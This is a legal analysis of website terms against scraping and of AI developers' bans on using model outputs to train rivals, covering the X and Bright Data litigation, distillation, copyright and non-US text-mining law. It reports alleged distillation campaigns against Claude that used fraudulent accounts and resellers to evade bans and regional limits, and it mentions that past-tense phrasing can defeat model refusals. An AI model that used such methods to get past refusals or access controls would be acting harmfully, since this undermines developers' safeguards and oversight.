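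Bloomberg Law's *X Looks to Beat AI Antitrust Claims From Israeli Data Company* (2025) reports that X answered that antitrust law does not force online services to open their systems to rivals and scrapers. That argument is strong against a demand for access, because companies can usually choose whom they deal with, but weaker against a complaint that X controls whom its customers deal with. Judge Alsup largely refused to dismiss the counterclaims, which also alleged that X had adopted its data practices to help Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025).

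X asked for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025) reports that X complained that a straightforward case had become a "sprawling antitrust litigation" over four markets, and warned that many other websites with similar bans could face the same claims. The warning was probably exaggerated, because a scraper making a monopoly claim must show that the website has market power, which a restaurant-review site with many rivals does not have. The companies settled in principle three weeks later, before Bright Data had to prove that X had market power.

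A successful antitrust counterclaim would not necessarily excuse a past breach of X's other terms, but it could make the clause against dealing with scrapers unenforceable. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust claim can also recover three times its damages. These risks give a platform a reason to settle even when it has a good contract claim.

Bright Data also accused X of "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse relief to a plaintiff that behaved improperly in the matter it is suing over. According to Calcalist, Bright Data alleged that xAI had asked to use Bright Data's proxies and scraping tools on other websites, including some with terms like X's. The allegation is embarrassing for X, but a court might think it too remote from X's dispute with Bright Data, because it concerns what xAI, a sister company, planned to do on other companies' websites.

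### Unfair terms and late enforcement

A court can also refuse to enforce a contract term that is unconscionable. In California this generally requires some unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as pressure or surprise, and some unfairness in the term itself. A court needs less of one when there is more of the other. Website terms usually involve some pressure, because a user cannot negotiate them. Judge Alsup called X's terms "adhesive" for this reason, but he was explaining why copyright law preempted them, and he did not hold them unconscionable.

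A professional scraper that knew the terms will struggle to show much surprise. A plain ban on scraping is not obviously one-sided, since a platform has to pay for its servers. hiQ argued that LinkedIn's ban was too unfair to enforce, but the argument failed. A scraper would have a better chance of challenging a very large liquidated damages charge, especially if it had done little harm. Even if that challenge succeeded, the other terms might still bind the scraper, because a court can usually remove an unfair clause and enforce the rest.

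A platform that knows of a breach and shows that it does not mean to object can waive its right to sue. Judge Chen left this question for a jury in the hiQ case, but the parties settled before trial. Platforms often include a clause saying that a delay in enforcing the terms is not a waiver. This helps the platform, although its conduct can sometimes waive that clause too.

A platform should not waive its rights by failing to act against scrapers it has not detected, because waiver requires knowledge of the claim. Waiver becomes a risk when staff identify a particular scraper, discuss it in emails and leave it alone until it becomes a competitor. A prompt letter of objection makes waiver much harder to argue. It can also prove that a scraper without an account knew of the website's terms, which the website must show to bind the scraper to them.

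## Whether AI developers can restrict the use of their outputs

An AI developer that accuses a customer of breaking its terms rarely has to argue about whether they had a contract, because customers open accounts, accept the terms and often pay. But the developer may have no rights in the material it wants to control. Unlike a photograph on X, which belongs to the photographer, an AI model's answer may belong to nobody, and most large developers give the customer whatever rights exist. No major developer appears to have sued over an output-use restriction by early December 2026, so predictions about how a court would rule rest on the scraping cases and older disputes over software.

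### Ownership and training in the developers' terms

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, users own their output but may not use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Business customers who accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also own their outputs, but may not use the service "to build a competing product or service". The table compares these terms with 2024 terms from Google and Meta, as quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), and with what the Chinese developer DeepSeek allowed when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

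| Developer | Who owns the output | Training other models on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (individuals, 2026) | The user, who also receives any rights OpenAI has | Forbidden if the model competes with OpenAI |
| Anthropic (businesses) | The customer, who receives any rights Anthropic has by complying with the terms | Forbidden if the model competes |
| Google (Gemini API, 2024) | Google does not claim ownership | Forbidden if the model competes with the service |
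| Meta (Llama 3 and 3.1, 2024) | The user owns the modifications and derivative works it makes | Allowed from Llama 3.1, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek (R1, 2025) | The user, who also receives any rights DeepSeek has | Allowed, including distillation |

Meta had been stricter a year earlier. Its Llama 2 licence of July 2023 prohibited using the model's outputs to improve another large language model. Meta and DeepSeek both published their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so they had less to protect by restricting the outputs.

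The word "compete" is open to argument. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses made exceptions for customers who use outputs to customise OpenAI's own models, or to train models that sort data and stay inside the customer's company. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are harder to interpret. They forbid users to develop competing products, a ban that expressly includes training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A hobbyist who uses Claude to train a model that identifies birds could argue that the model competes with nothing Anthropic sells, but Anthropic could reply that its terms class every AI model as a competitor.

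In the Bright Data case, Judge Chen interpreted a similar ambiguity against Meta because Meta had drafted the terms. Anthropic's business customers may not be able to rely on that rule, because they agree with Anthropic that neither side counts as the drafter.

The restrictions also cover more than distillation. A rival developer that asked Claude to write the software for training its next model would be using the service to build a competing product, even if none of Claude's answers became training data.

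### What distillation looks like, and how to prove it

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends thousands of prompts to a stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on the prompts and answers until that model tends to answer as the stronger one did. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way in 2023 by training one of Meta's Llama models on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Henderson and Lemley describe Alpaca as much smaller than ChatGPT but similar in its output.

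A developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, then use the grades in further training. Or it can ask the stronger model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, so that the developer's own model can learn from the method as well as the result.

Distillation is lawful and common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The prompts can also look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst who explains its reasoning in full. Any business might send that once, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

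To prove a breach, the developer would have to show how the customer used the answers. Its own records list who asked for what, when, and from which accounts, but they contain no direct evidence of that use. A customer might reply that it was only testing Claude against its own model, since tests also involve long series of similar questions. The best evidence would probably be the customer's training data, which the developer could demand once a lawsuit was under way.

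A rival model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weaker evidence of copying, because it may have picked up the name from conversations people posted online. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers have also tried to mark a model's output with hidden patterns that would show up in a model trained on it. A mark that survived training would help a developer prove copying even without the rival's files.

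### Bans and public accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. The year before, OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked accounts they believed DeepSeek was using. OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

Anthropic gave far more detail in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said the three had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account would not necessarily have stood out.

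Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total. A company accused of 150,000 exchanges could more plausibly claim that it was only running tests than one accused of 13 million. But DeepSeek would also have to explain the content of its alleged requests, which included grading tasks, requests for written-out reasoning, and requests for politically acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders.

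Anthropic says it identified the companies using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. According to Anthropic, the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is good circumstantial evidence that MiniMax was collecting training data, since a company doing so would want outputs from the best available model. However, Anthropic has published only a summary of its findings, and no court has tested them.

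As Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported, Anthropic said the three companies had violated its terms of service, and it also cited its rules on where people may use Claude. Fortune (2026) described the complaint more broadly, writing that Anthropic had accused them of violating "corporate law".

Anthropic listed technical and practical measures in response, but not a lawsuit. It built software to detect suspicious patterns, shared information with other developers and cloud providers, and tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers.

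Banning an account is much easier than suing its owner. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule on competing products, without owing the customer anything for the interruption. But a ban works poorly against a company that can open another account. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the three developers allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

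A developer may have brought a claim despite the lack of lawsuits, since OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to take most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. But both companies can still go to court for an injunction, and a developer that wanted to stop a rival would have good reason to do so publicly.

### Copyright in AI outputs

A developer that owned the copyright in its model's answers could sue anyone who copied them, including people who had never accepted its terms. American law makes that ownership unlikely. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would register only material with a human author, and compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so that person has not written the poem. The federal appeals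 court in Washington, D.C., confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author of a copyrighted work must be human.

People can still own what they add. The Copyright Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as a whole but refused protection for the individual pictures, which its author had made with an image generator. A very creative prompt might also qualify for protection. In both situations the customer would own the copyright, as Henderson and Lemley point out, and the developer would have no copyright to sue over. OpenAI assigns its rights in an output "if any", and it may have none to assign.

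Section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical barriers, probably does not help the developer either, because the barrier must protect a copyrighted work. Google lost part of its case against SerpApi for that reason. Developers train models not to recite copyrighted books they have memorised, and Henderson and Lemley consider the argument that these refusals are such a barrier. They find it unconvincing, partly because a user can defeat some refusals by putting a request in the past tense. A developer would also be reluctant to argue that its model contains other people's books while authors are suing it for that.

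Developers who publish their weights have a similar problem. Someone who breaks a normal software licence can face an infringement suit, because only the licence allowed the copying. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, because an automated process sets them and their function is purely practical. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people who hosted its first Llama model without permission, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

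### Henderson and Lemley's case against the restrictions

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think courts are more likely to strike down an AI developer's ban on training competing models than any other part of its terms.

Henderson and Lemley compare a ban on distillation to the terms for song lyrics in Genius's Second Circuit case against Google, and call the two situations almost the same. Genius did not own the lyrics but tried to control what Google did with them. Henderson and Lemley also find support in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), where the Fifth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a Louisiana statute allowing software makers to forbid customers to decompile a program, or reconstruct its code from the finished product.

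Many other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* and generally enforce contracts over uncopyrighted material. Henderson and Lemley answer that Judge Easterbrook did not rule on conflict preemption in that case, although the parties had raised it in their briefs. A court that follows him on section 301 could therefore still adopt Judge Alsup's reasoning in the X case. They think every part of that reasoning applies to a ban on training. Such a ban would give the developer control over material that Congress left free for anyone to use, limit what customers can do with answers the developer has told them they own, and take away the fair use argument that developers rely on when they train on other people's work.

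They are more sympathetic to rules against harmful uses. A ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and reputation, which have little to do with copying. The two authors would still prefer that legislators, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI are unacceptable.

### Why a court might enforce them anyway

The law often lets a company turn a customer away but forbids it to impose particular conditions. For this reason, Henderson and Lemley reject the simplest argument for letting developers restrict the use of their outputs, which is that a developer who may refuse to serve someone may also serve them on any condition it likes.

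A better reply is that a customer of an AI developer is buying a service. X's posts were already on public pages when Bright Data collected them, whereas Claude's answer to a new question doesn't exist until someone asks the question and Anthropic runs expensive computers to produce it. The customer can bargain over access to that service or buy it from someone else. A developer that sells answers cheaply for ordinary use but refuses to sell them for building a rival resembles ProCD, which charged the public less than it charged businesses.

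This also weakens the analogy with X. Judge Alsup objected that X overrode the wishes of users who might have been happy for Bright Data to copy their posts. With an AI output, the only likely owner is the customer, who agreed to the restriction. A customer can own an output and still promise not to use it in a certain way. The restriction also leaves the public free to use the ideas and facts in an answer, most of which are available elsewhere. A company that wants to distil a strong model can turn to a developer that permits it, such as DeepSeek, which did so in 2025.

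The developers' best precedent in the Ninth Circuit is *Altera v. Clear Logic*, which held that copyright law did not preempt a chip maker's limit on how customers used its software's output. AI developers set a similar limit, also to keep customers from helping a competitor. But *Altera* concerned express preemption under section 301 of the Copyright Act, so it does not fully answer an argument about conflict preemption.

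Developers can also point out that they let customers copy, publish and sell their outputs. They object only to one use, and copyright law gives nobody a general right to control use. This argument would be awkward for OpenAI. Judge Stein rejected a similar distinction between use and copying when he dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against the company, and a customer accused of distillation would certainly cite that ruling.

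How a customer agrees to the terms may matter as much as their wording. Judge Alsup was concerned with standard terms that X imposed on the public, not with contracts that two sophisticated companies negotiate. A ban on competing models is therefore safer from his objection in an agreement that a bank negotiates with OpenAI. A programmer who clicks through the standard terms for a few dollars' worth of access is more like X's users, though still a paying customer.

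Finally, a developer might claim an interest that copyright law does not serve. Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. A judge could give this safety interest some weight, as Judge Alsup said he might do for privacy. But Anthropic's clause against competing products applies whether or not those products are safe. A term requiring anyone who distills Claude to preserve its safeguards would fit the argument better.

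The developers' position on preemption seems stronger than X's was, especially in California and against business customers, but it is weaker in New York, where a judge who follows *ML Genius* may treat the customer's payment as irrelevant.

### Outputs that customers publish

Terms of service don't help a developer against someone who never used its service. People post conversations with chatbots online, and researchers gather them into datasets that anyone can download. In 2023 Google denied a report that it had trained its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users shared them. If the report had been true, OpenAI would have had a weak contract claim, because Google could have collected the conversations without using ChatGPT.

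A company might avoid liability even if it did have an account. OpenAI forbids customers to use "Output" to develop competing models, but defines it as what a user receives in response to his or her own input. On a natural reading, that definition does not cover another person's published conversation. Anthropic's restriction concerns access to its services, and downloading a dataset does not require that access. Judge Chen read Meta's terms just as closely when he decided that a logged-out visitor did not "use" Facebook.

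A developer could try suing the customer who published the answers. Henderson and Lemley note that AI developers generally let customers share outputs, so publishing them is not a breach in itself. But Anthropic forbids business customers to support someone else's attempt to build a competing product. That would cover a customer who collected answers on a rival's behalf, but hardly one who posted a conversation that a rival later found.

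A developer that banned publication of its model's outputs would make its product much less useful, since people use AI models largely to write things that others will read. So this gap is probably permanent. It may matter less in practice than it seems, because a company that wants its model to have particular skills needs answers to carefully chosen questions, and published conversations are a poor substitute.

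### Restraints on competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for customers outside Europe, and California law restricts non-compete agreements unusually tightly. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts apply this strictly to employees, so they can usually join a rival even if their contract forbids it.

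California courts are more flexible about agreements between companies. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the Supreme Court of California held that a court should judge such agreements by a rule of reason, asking whether the restraint promotes or harms competition on balance. An AI developer can argue that its restriction is mild, because a customer remains free to build a competing model without the developer's help. It can add that few companies would spend billions of dollars on a model that rivals could cheaply imitate.

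That defence weakens as the restriction widens. Anthropic invites businesses to build products on Claude but forbids them to build any that compete with its own. It has also moved into its customers' markets, for example by releasing agents for financial services. A start-up that had spent years selling a financial assistant built on Claude might then find itself competing with Anthropic. A judge would probably have more sympathy for that start-up than for a company that had copied Claude's abilities to make a substitute.

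A customer could also use federal antitrust law to challenge a promise not to compete. Henderson and Lemley think this would have a better chance of succeeding than demanding access, which would likely fail because companies are generally free to choose their customers. They cite *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), in which a judge refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave companies better access to its data if they agreed not to compete with it.

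However, the customer would normally have to show that the developer had market power, and several companies sell strong models. Customers have fewer alternatives if most of the leading American developers impose similar restrictions, but similar terms do not by themselves prove that the companies agreed with each other to impose them.

A related defence, copyright misuse, applies to claims for copyright infringement. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The defence is less useful against an AI developer without a copyright, which would sue for breach of contract instead.

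### What a developer could recover

Scrapers take pages without paying, but a customer who distils a model through a paid account has usually bought every answer, so the developer has covered at least some of its computing costs. If the developer would never have sold permission to train a competitor, it has not lost a licence fee either. Its real loss is the business that the new model takes away. To prove that loss, it would have to separate the effect of its answers from everything else that made the rival successful, including the rival's research, other data and prices.

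Anthropic's commercial terms make it harder for the company to recover damages from customers who breach them. Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and the terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a customer pays $2 million in a year and breaches the terms by training a model that costs Anthropic $100 million in sales. Anthropic could recover at most $2 million, and its lost profits would not count towards that amount. Such limits mainly protect developers from claims by their customers, but these also apply to Anthropic's own claims.

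OpenAI drafted its business agreement more carefully. The May 2025 version allowed OpenAI to recover lost profits from a customer that broke its restrictions. A 12-month limit on the total still applied, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Deliberate distillation through false accounts would be a fairly strong example of wilful misconduct. Anthropic's consumer terms limit Anthropic's liability but not the user's.

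A developer might get around a contract's limit on damages by suing for fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to sell a copy of the company's barbecue sauce to the company's main customer. The Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful wrongs such as fraud, but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. If a company lied about its identity to open accounts, the developer could have a separate fraud claim, but would still have to prove that the lie caused its loss.

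Claims about access can be much easier to make than claims about the use of outputs, as the alleged Chinese campaigns show. Anthropic says the companies used false accounts, evaded its regional restrictions and came back after bans. Those allegations do not depend on who owns Claude's answers, so preemption threatens them much less. They also somewhat resemble the facts of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using password-protected accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act helps AI developers, but they mostly discuss people who had permission to use a model and then misused it.

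An injunction would be more valuable than capped damages, but it may be hard to enforce against a foreign company. An American judge can order a company in Beijing to stop using Claude, but may have no practical way to make it obey if its staff, computers and money are all in China. The order would be easier to enforce if the company sold its models through American cloud providers or had property in the United States.

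An arbitration award may be easier to enforce in China than a court judgment, because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce the award on public policy grounds. Anthropic would also first have to show that the company was a party to its terms. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller agreed to the terms, and Anthropic would need to prove that the reseller was acting as the company's agent or sue the company for inducing the breach.

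### The charge of inconsistency

AI developers trained their models on enormous amounts of web text, mostly without asking, and now forbid others to train on the models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". Developers still face complaints about their training data, including a suit against Anthropic for nearly $50 million by the owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley. The owners allege, among other things, that Anthropic trained on the lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*.

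The terms themselves contain the same asymmetry. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and in some cases even if they do, but consumers may not use the same conversations to train a competing model. OpenAI's terms for individuals are similar. Anthropic's terms for business customers are more equal, because it promises not to train on their material.

Developers have a reasonable answer to part of this. Much of the text they collected was on public pages whose owners had no contract with them, whereas their own customers expressly agreed to limits on using outputs. Distilling a model to build a direct substitute also differs from learning from millions of sources to make a new kind of product. The Third Circuit drew a similar distinction when it ruled against Ross for using Westlaw's headnotes to compete with Westlaw.

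The answer is weaker where a website did forbid scraping and the developer knew it, as Reddit alleges against Anthropic. AI models may also compete with their sources. Publishers complain that people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting their sites, and they may see little difference between a substitute and a new kind of product.

A developer's inconsistency is not a defence to breach of contract, so a distiller cannot excuse a false account by pointing out that Anthropic once scraped Reddit. The inconsistency might matter more when a developer asks for an injunction, which a judge has some discretion to refuse. It matters most for litigation strategy. In Reddit's case, Anthropic argues that copyright law overrides a contract restricting the use of text that the plaintiff does not own. If Anthropic wins on a broad version of that argument, the next company it accuses of distilling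 Claude can cite the precedent.

Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is one reason developers have not sued. They think companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may gain more from weak contractual limits on scraping than from strong limits on the use of their outputs. A developer could avoid the contradiction by arguing that contracts may govern access to a private, paid service but not the copying of public pages. That position is coherent, and it would let Anthropic pursue companies that used fake accounts. The developer would also have to accept that websites can sue AI developers who get past a login, and give up contract claims over published outputs.

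## Contract terms against scraping outside the United States

The preemption doctrine that defeated X's copying claims is a US doctrine. Legislatures elsewhere more often specify by statute which copyright exceptions a contract may not remove. If no statute voids a ban on scraping, the ban generally binds anyone who agreed to it. Website terms are therefore stronger in some countries than in the United States and weaker in others. In the European Union, they can also affect a scraper that never agreed to them.

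### Ryanair v. PR Aviation

PR Aviation, a Dutch company, ran a website where people could compare low-cost flights and pay a commission to book them. For each search, it automatically collected data from sources that included a dataset linked to Ryanair's website. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting its terms, which prohibited commercial "screen scraping" without a written licence. Ryanair sued for infringement of its rights in the data and for breach of those terms.

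A 1996 EU directive protects databases in two ways. Copyright covers a database whose selection or arrangement is its author's own intellectual creation. The sui generis right, a special right for databases, covers a database whose contents took substantial investment to obtain, verify or present, and lets its maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of them. Lawful users may still do whatever normal use of a copyrighted database requires, and they may take insubstantial parts of a database covered by the sui generis right. Article 15 of the directive voids any contract term that removes these freedoms.

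The appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for PR Aviation. It found no substantial investment in creating the dataset, and thought that even if Ryanair had some copyright, its terms could not forbid PR Aviation's normal use of the site. The Dutch Supreme Court concluded that the data was not original enough for copyright. Ryanair's database therefore seemed to be protected by neither copyright nor the database right, and the court asked the EU's highest court whether users of such a database still had the freedoms that the EU Database Directive gives lawful users.

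In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the freedoms the Database Directive gives users do not apply where the owner has no rights under the directive, because those freedoms exist to limit such rights. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

An airline with an unprotected list of flights can thus impose stricter terms than the maker of a protected database. PR Aviation objected that this would make protection less valuable. The judges replied that the owner of a protected database has rights against everybody, automatically and without any contract. Ryanair could rely only on its terms, which, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss points out, would not have bound someone who took the same data from the comparison site.

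Judge Alsup reasoned almost the opposite way in the X case. He thought X should not be able to use a contract to gain control over likes and user names that copyright law had withheld. The European judges treated the absence of protection as a reason to leave the matter to contract, but they only had to interpret one directive and did not consider whether the public has a general interest in copying facts.

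The odd difference between protected and unprotected databases matters less for AI training than for price comparison. Copying most of a protected database means taking a substantial part of it, so the freedom to take insubstantial parts does not help the developer. That freedom is more useful to an AI assistant that looks up a few fares for one customer.

### The mining exceptions

In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive with two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Both exceptions require lawful access to the material.

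Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Under Article 7, a contract term that conflicts with this exception is unenforceable. A university with lawful access to a journal can therefore mine it for research even after accepting terms that forbid mining.

Anyone, including a company, can rely on Article 4 for any purpose. However, the rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine, and Article 7 does not stop contracts from overriding this exception. For material on the public web, the directive's recitals require a "machine-readable" reservation, and they mention a website's terms and conditions as one place to put it. They do not specify whether an ordinary English sentence in those terms counts as machine-readable.

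A reservation takes effect without the scraper's agreement. Once a rights holder has validly reserved the right to mine its works, the Article 4 exception no longer applies and unlicensed copying can infringe copyright. A publisher could therefore rely on a reservation in its terms against a developer that had never read them. In the United States, the same reservation would have little effect unless the publisher could show that the developer had agreed to the terms.

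A publisher may still have a contract claim even if its ban on mining is not machine-readable. If a developer opens an account, ticks a box accepting such a ban, and then mines the site, Article 4 would probably excuse it from copyright infringement, but nothing in Article 7 would excuse it from its promise. The rule about machine-readable reservations protects people who run crawlers across millions of sites and cannot read each site's terms. This developer had a chance to read them, which weakens the objection it could raise that enforcing the promise would make the rule easy to avoid.

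### Kneschke v. LAION

LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets for AI research. In the second half of 2021 it built one with 5.85 billion entries, each pairing the web address of an image with a description of it. LAION started from an American dataset of web addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images, and used software to remove entries whose descriptions matched their images poorly. The published dataset does not include the images themselves.

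One of the images was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement, so the courts had to consider whether those words reserved the right to mine data, not whether LAION had a contract with the agency.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because it thought the research exception covered LAION. It also suggested that, under the general exception, a reservation in plain language could be machine-readable because AI systems can now interpret such text. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) criticises the court for not addressing the state of language models in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

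The Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled against Kneschke in December 2025, but it took a different view of the reservation. It held that both exceptions covered LAION and that the agency's terms contained no valid reservation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the judges accepted that the law prescribes no particular format, but thought a machine must be able to interpret the reservation as well as load the page. The agency's terms did not mention text and data mining, so a machine would have had to infer that a ban on bots and scraping also covered mining. The court found that no technology available in 2021 could do that. Kneschke had the burden of proving otherwise, according to the court press release reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

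On this reasoning, the same sentence could be ineffective in 2021 and effective in 2026. A developer that sells a model capable of summarising a contract would struggle to argue that machines cannot understand a website's terms. It would do better to argue about cost, since a crawler that loads billions of pages does not normally run a language model over each site's legal notices. The Hamburg judges did not have to decide whether the standard is what the best available software can do or what an ordinary crawler does.

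Courts elsewhere in the EU have also disagreed. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* contrasts a 2024 Amsterdam ruling with a Danish one from October 2025. The Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice, while the Danish court held that a ban on scraping or mining stated on a publicly accessible web page could be enough. Neither case was about AI training.

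The Hamburg ruling is also limited on training. The judges held that checking whether descriptions match images is itself mining, so their ruling did not depend on whether the exception covers later uses of the dataset, although they saw no reason to exclude training. A Munich court had read the exception more narrowly a month earlier, in a suit over song lyrics brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that the exception covers copies made while compiling training data but not those made in training the model. An appeal was pending.

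Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing of Kneschke's further appeal for September 3, 2026, and is due to rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The court could decide the case on the research exception alone, which would leave the question about plain-language terms open for commercial developers.

### The opinion in Like Company v. Google

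Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its news articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, published his opinion on the case. It does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Szpunar thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He gave his views anyway. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally permits training, which is a broader view than the Munich ruling took. But he warns in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

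*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he would accept robots.txt as a reservation, as well as a reservation in a website's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A test based on crawlers would favour developers more than one based on the most capable language model. His approach also gives robots.txt an importance that it lacks under section 1201 in the United States, because ignoring the file in the EU could turn lawful mining into infringement.

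Reservations about training may not help a publisher much when a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. Szpunar would then ask whether the chatbot got past an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or reproduced the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly license this reuse. The chatbot may still repeat the article's facts, and a publisher that wanted to prevent this would need a contract with the chatbot's provider.

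The European Commission has consulted on opt-out protocols. The law firm Garrigues describes the aim as technical signals that people can verify. An agreed signal would spare developers from guessing what a website's terms mean, but websites would find it harder to rely on a vague ban on bots.

### Canada

Canada has no specific exception for text and data mining. A developer that copies articles there without a licence would probably have to rely on fair dealing, a defence that covers research and a few other listed purposes. Canada's Copyright Act has no equivalent of section 301 of the US Copyright Act, and no general rule that voids contracts restricting fair dealing.

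Canadian courts have also enforced website terms against a scraper. In *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications* (2011), the property search site Zoocasa had copied listings from the website of the estate agency Century 21. The British Columbia Supreme Court held that Zoocasa had accepted the website's terms because it knew of them and continued to use the site. The court ordered Zoocasa to stop, but awarded only $1,000 in nominal damages for the breach.

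A group of news publishers, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, bypassed technical protections and breached their websites' terms of use. They also claim unjust enrichment. Unlike Reddit, they plead copyright infringement too, so they do not rely on the terms of use to make up for a lack of copyright ownership.

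OpenAI argued that the case did not belong in Ontario, partly because it had trained its models elsewhere. The contract claim helped the publishers answer this objection. Ontario courts can hear a case against a foreign company if the dispute has a real and substantial connection with the province, and a contract made there is one recognised connection. In November 2025 Justice Jessica Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court let the case go ahead in the province. She found a good arguable case that OpenAI did business in Ontario and that the alleged contracts were made there.

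That is a low standard, and the ruling concerns only where the publishers may sue. They would still have to prove at trial that OpenAI knew of their terms and accepted them. If OpenAI then showed that training was fair dealing, the court would have to decide whether a contract can remove that defence. OpenAI could cite *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a "user's right". The publishers could reply that people often give up rights by contract, and that the legislature has not forbidden them to give up this one.

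### Singapore

Singapore gives websites the least power to forbid training. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using them as examples to improve a computer program. The exception covers commercial developers, and rights holders cannot opt out. Section 187 voids any contract term to the extent that it excludes or restricts this use, even indirectly. So if a developer ticks a box promising not to train on a newspaper's articles, the newspaper cannot enforce that promise against copying within the exception.

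However, the developer must have lawful access. The Act lists bypassing a paywall and breaching a database's terms of use (other than terms that section 187 voids) as examples of unlawful access. A newspaper can therefore require readers to buy a subscription, and a developer that evades this requirement loses the exception.

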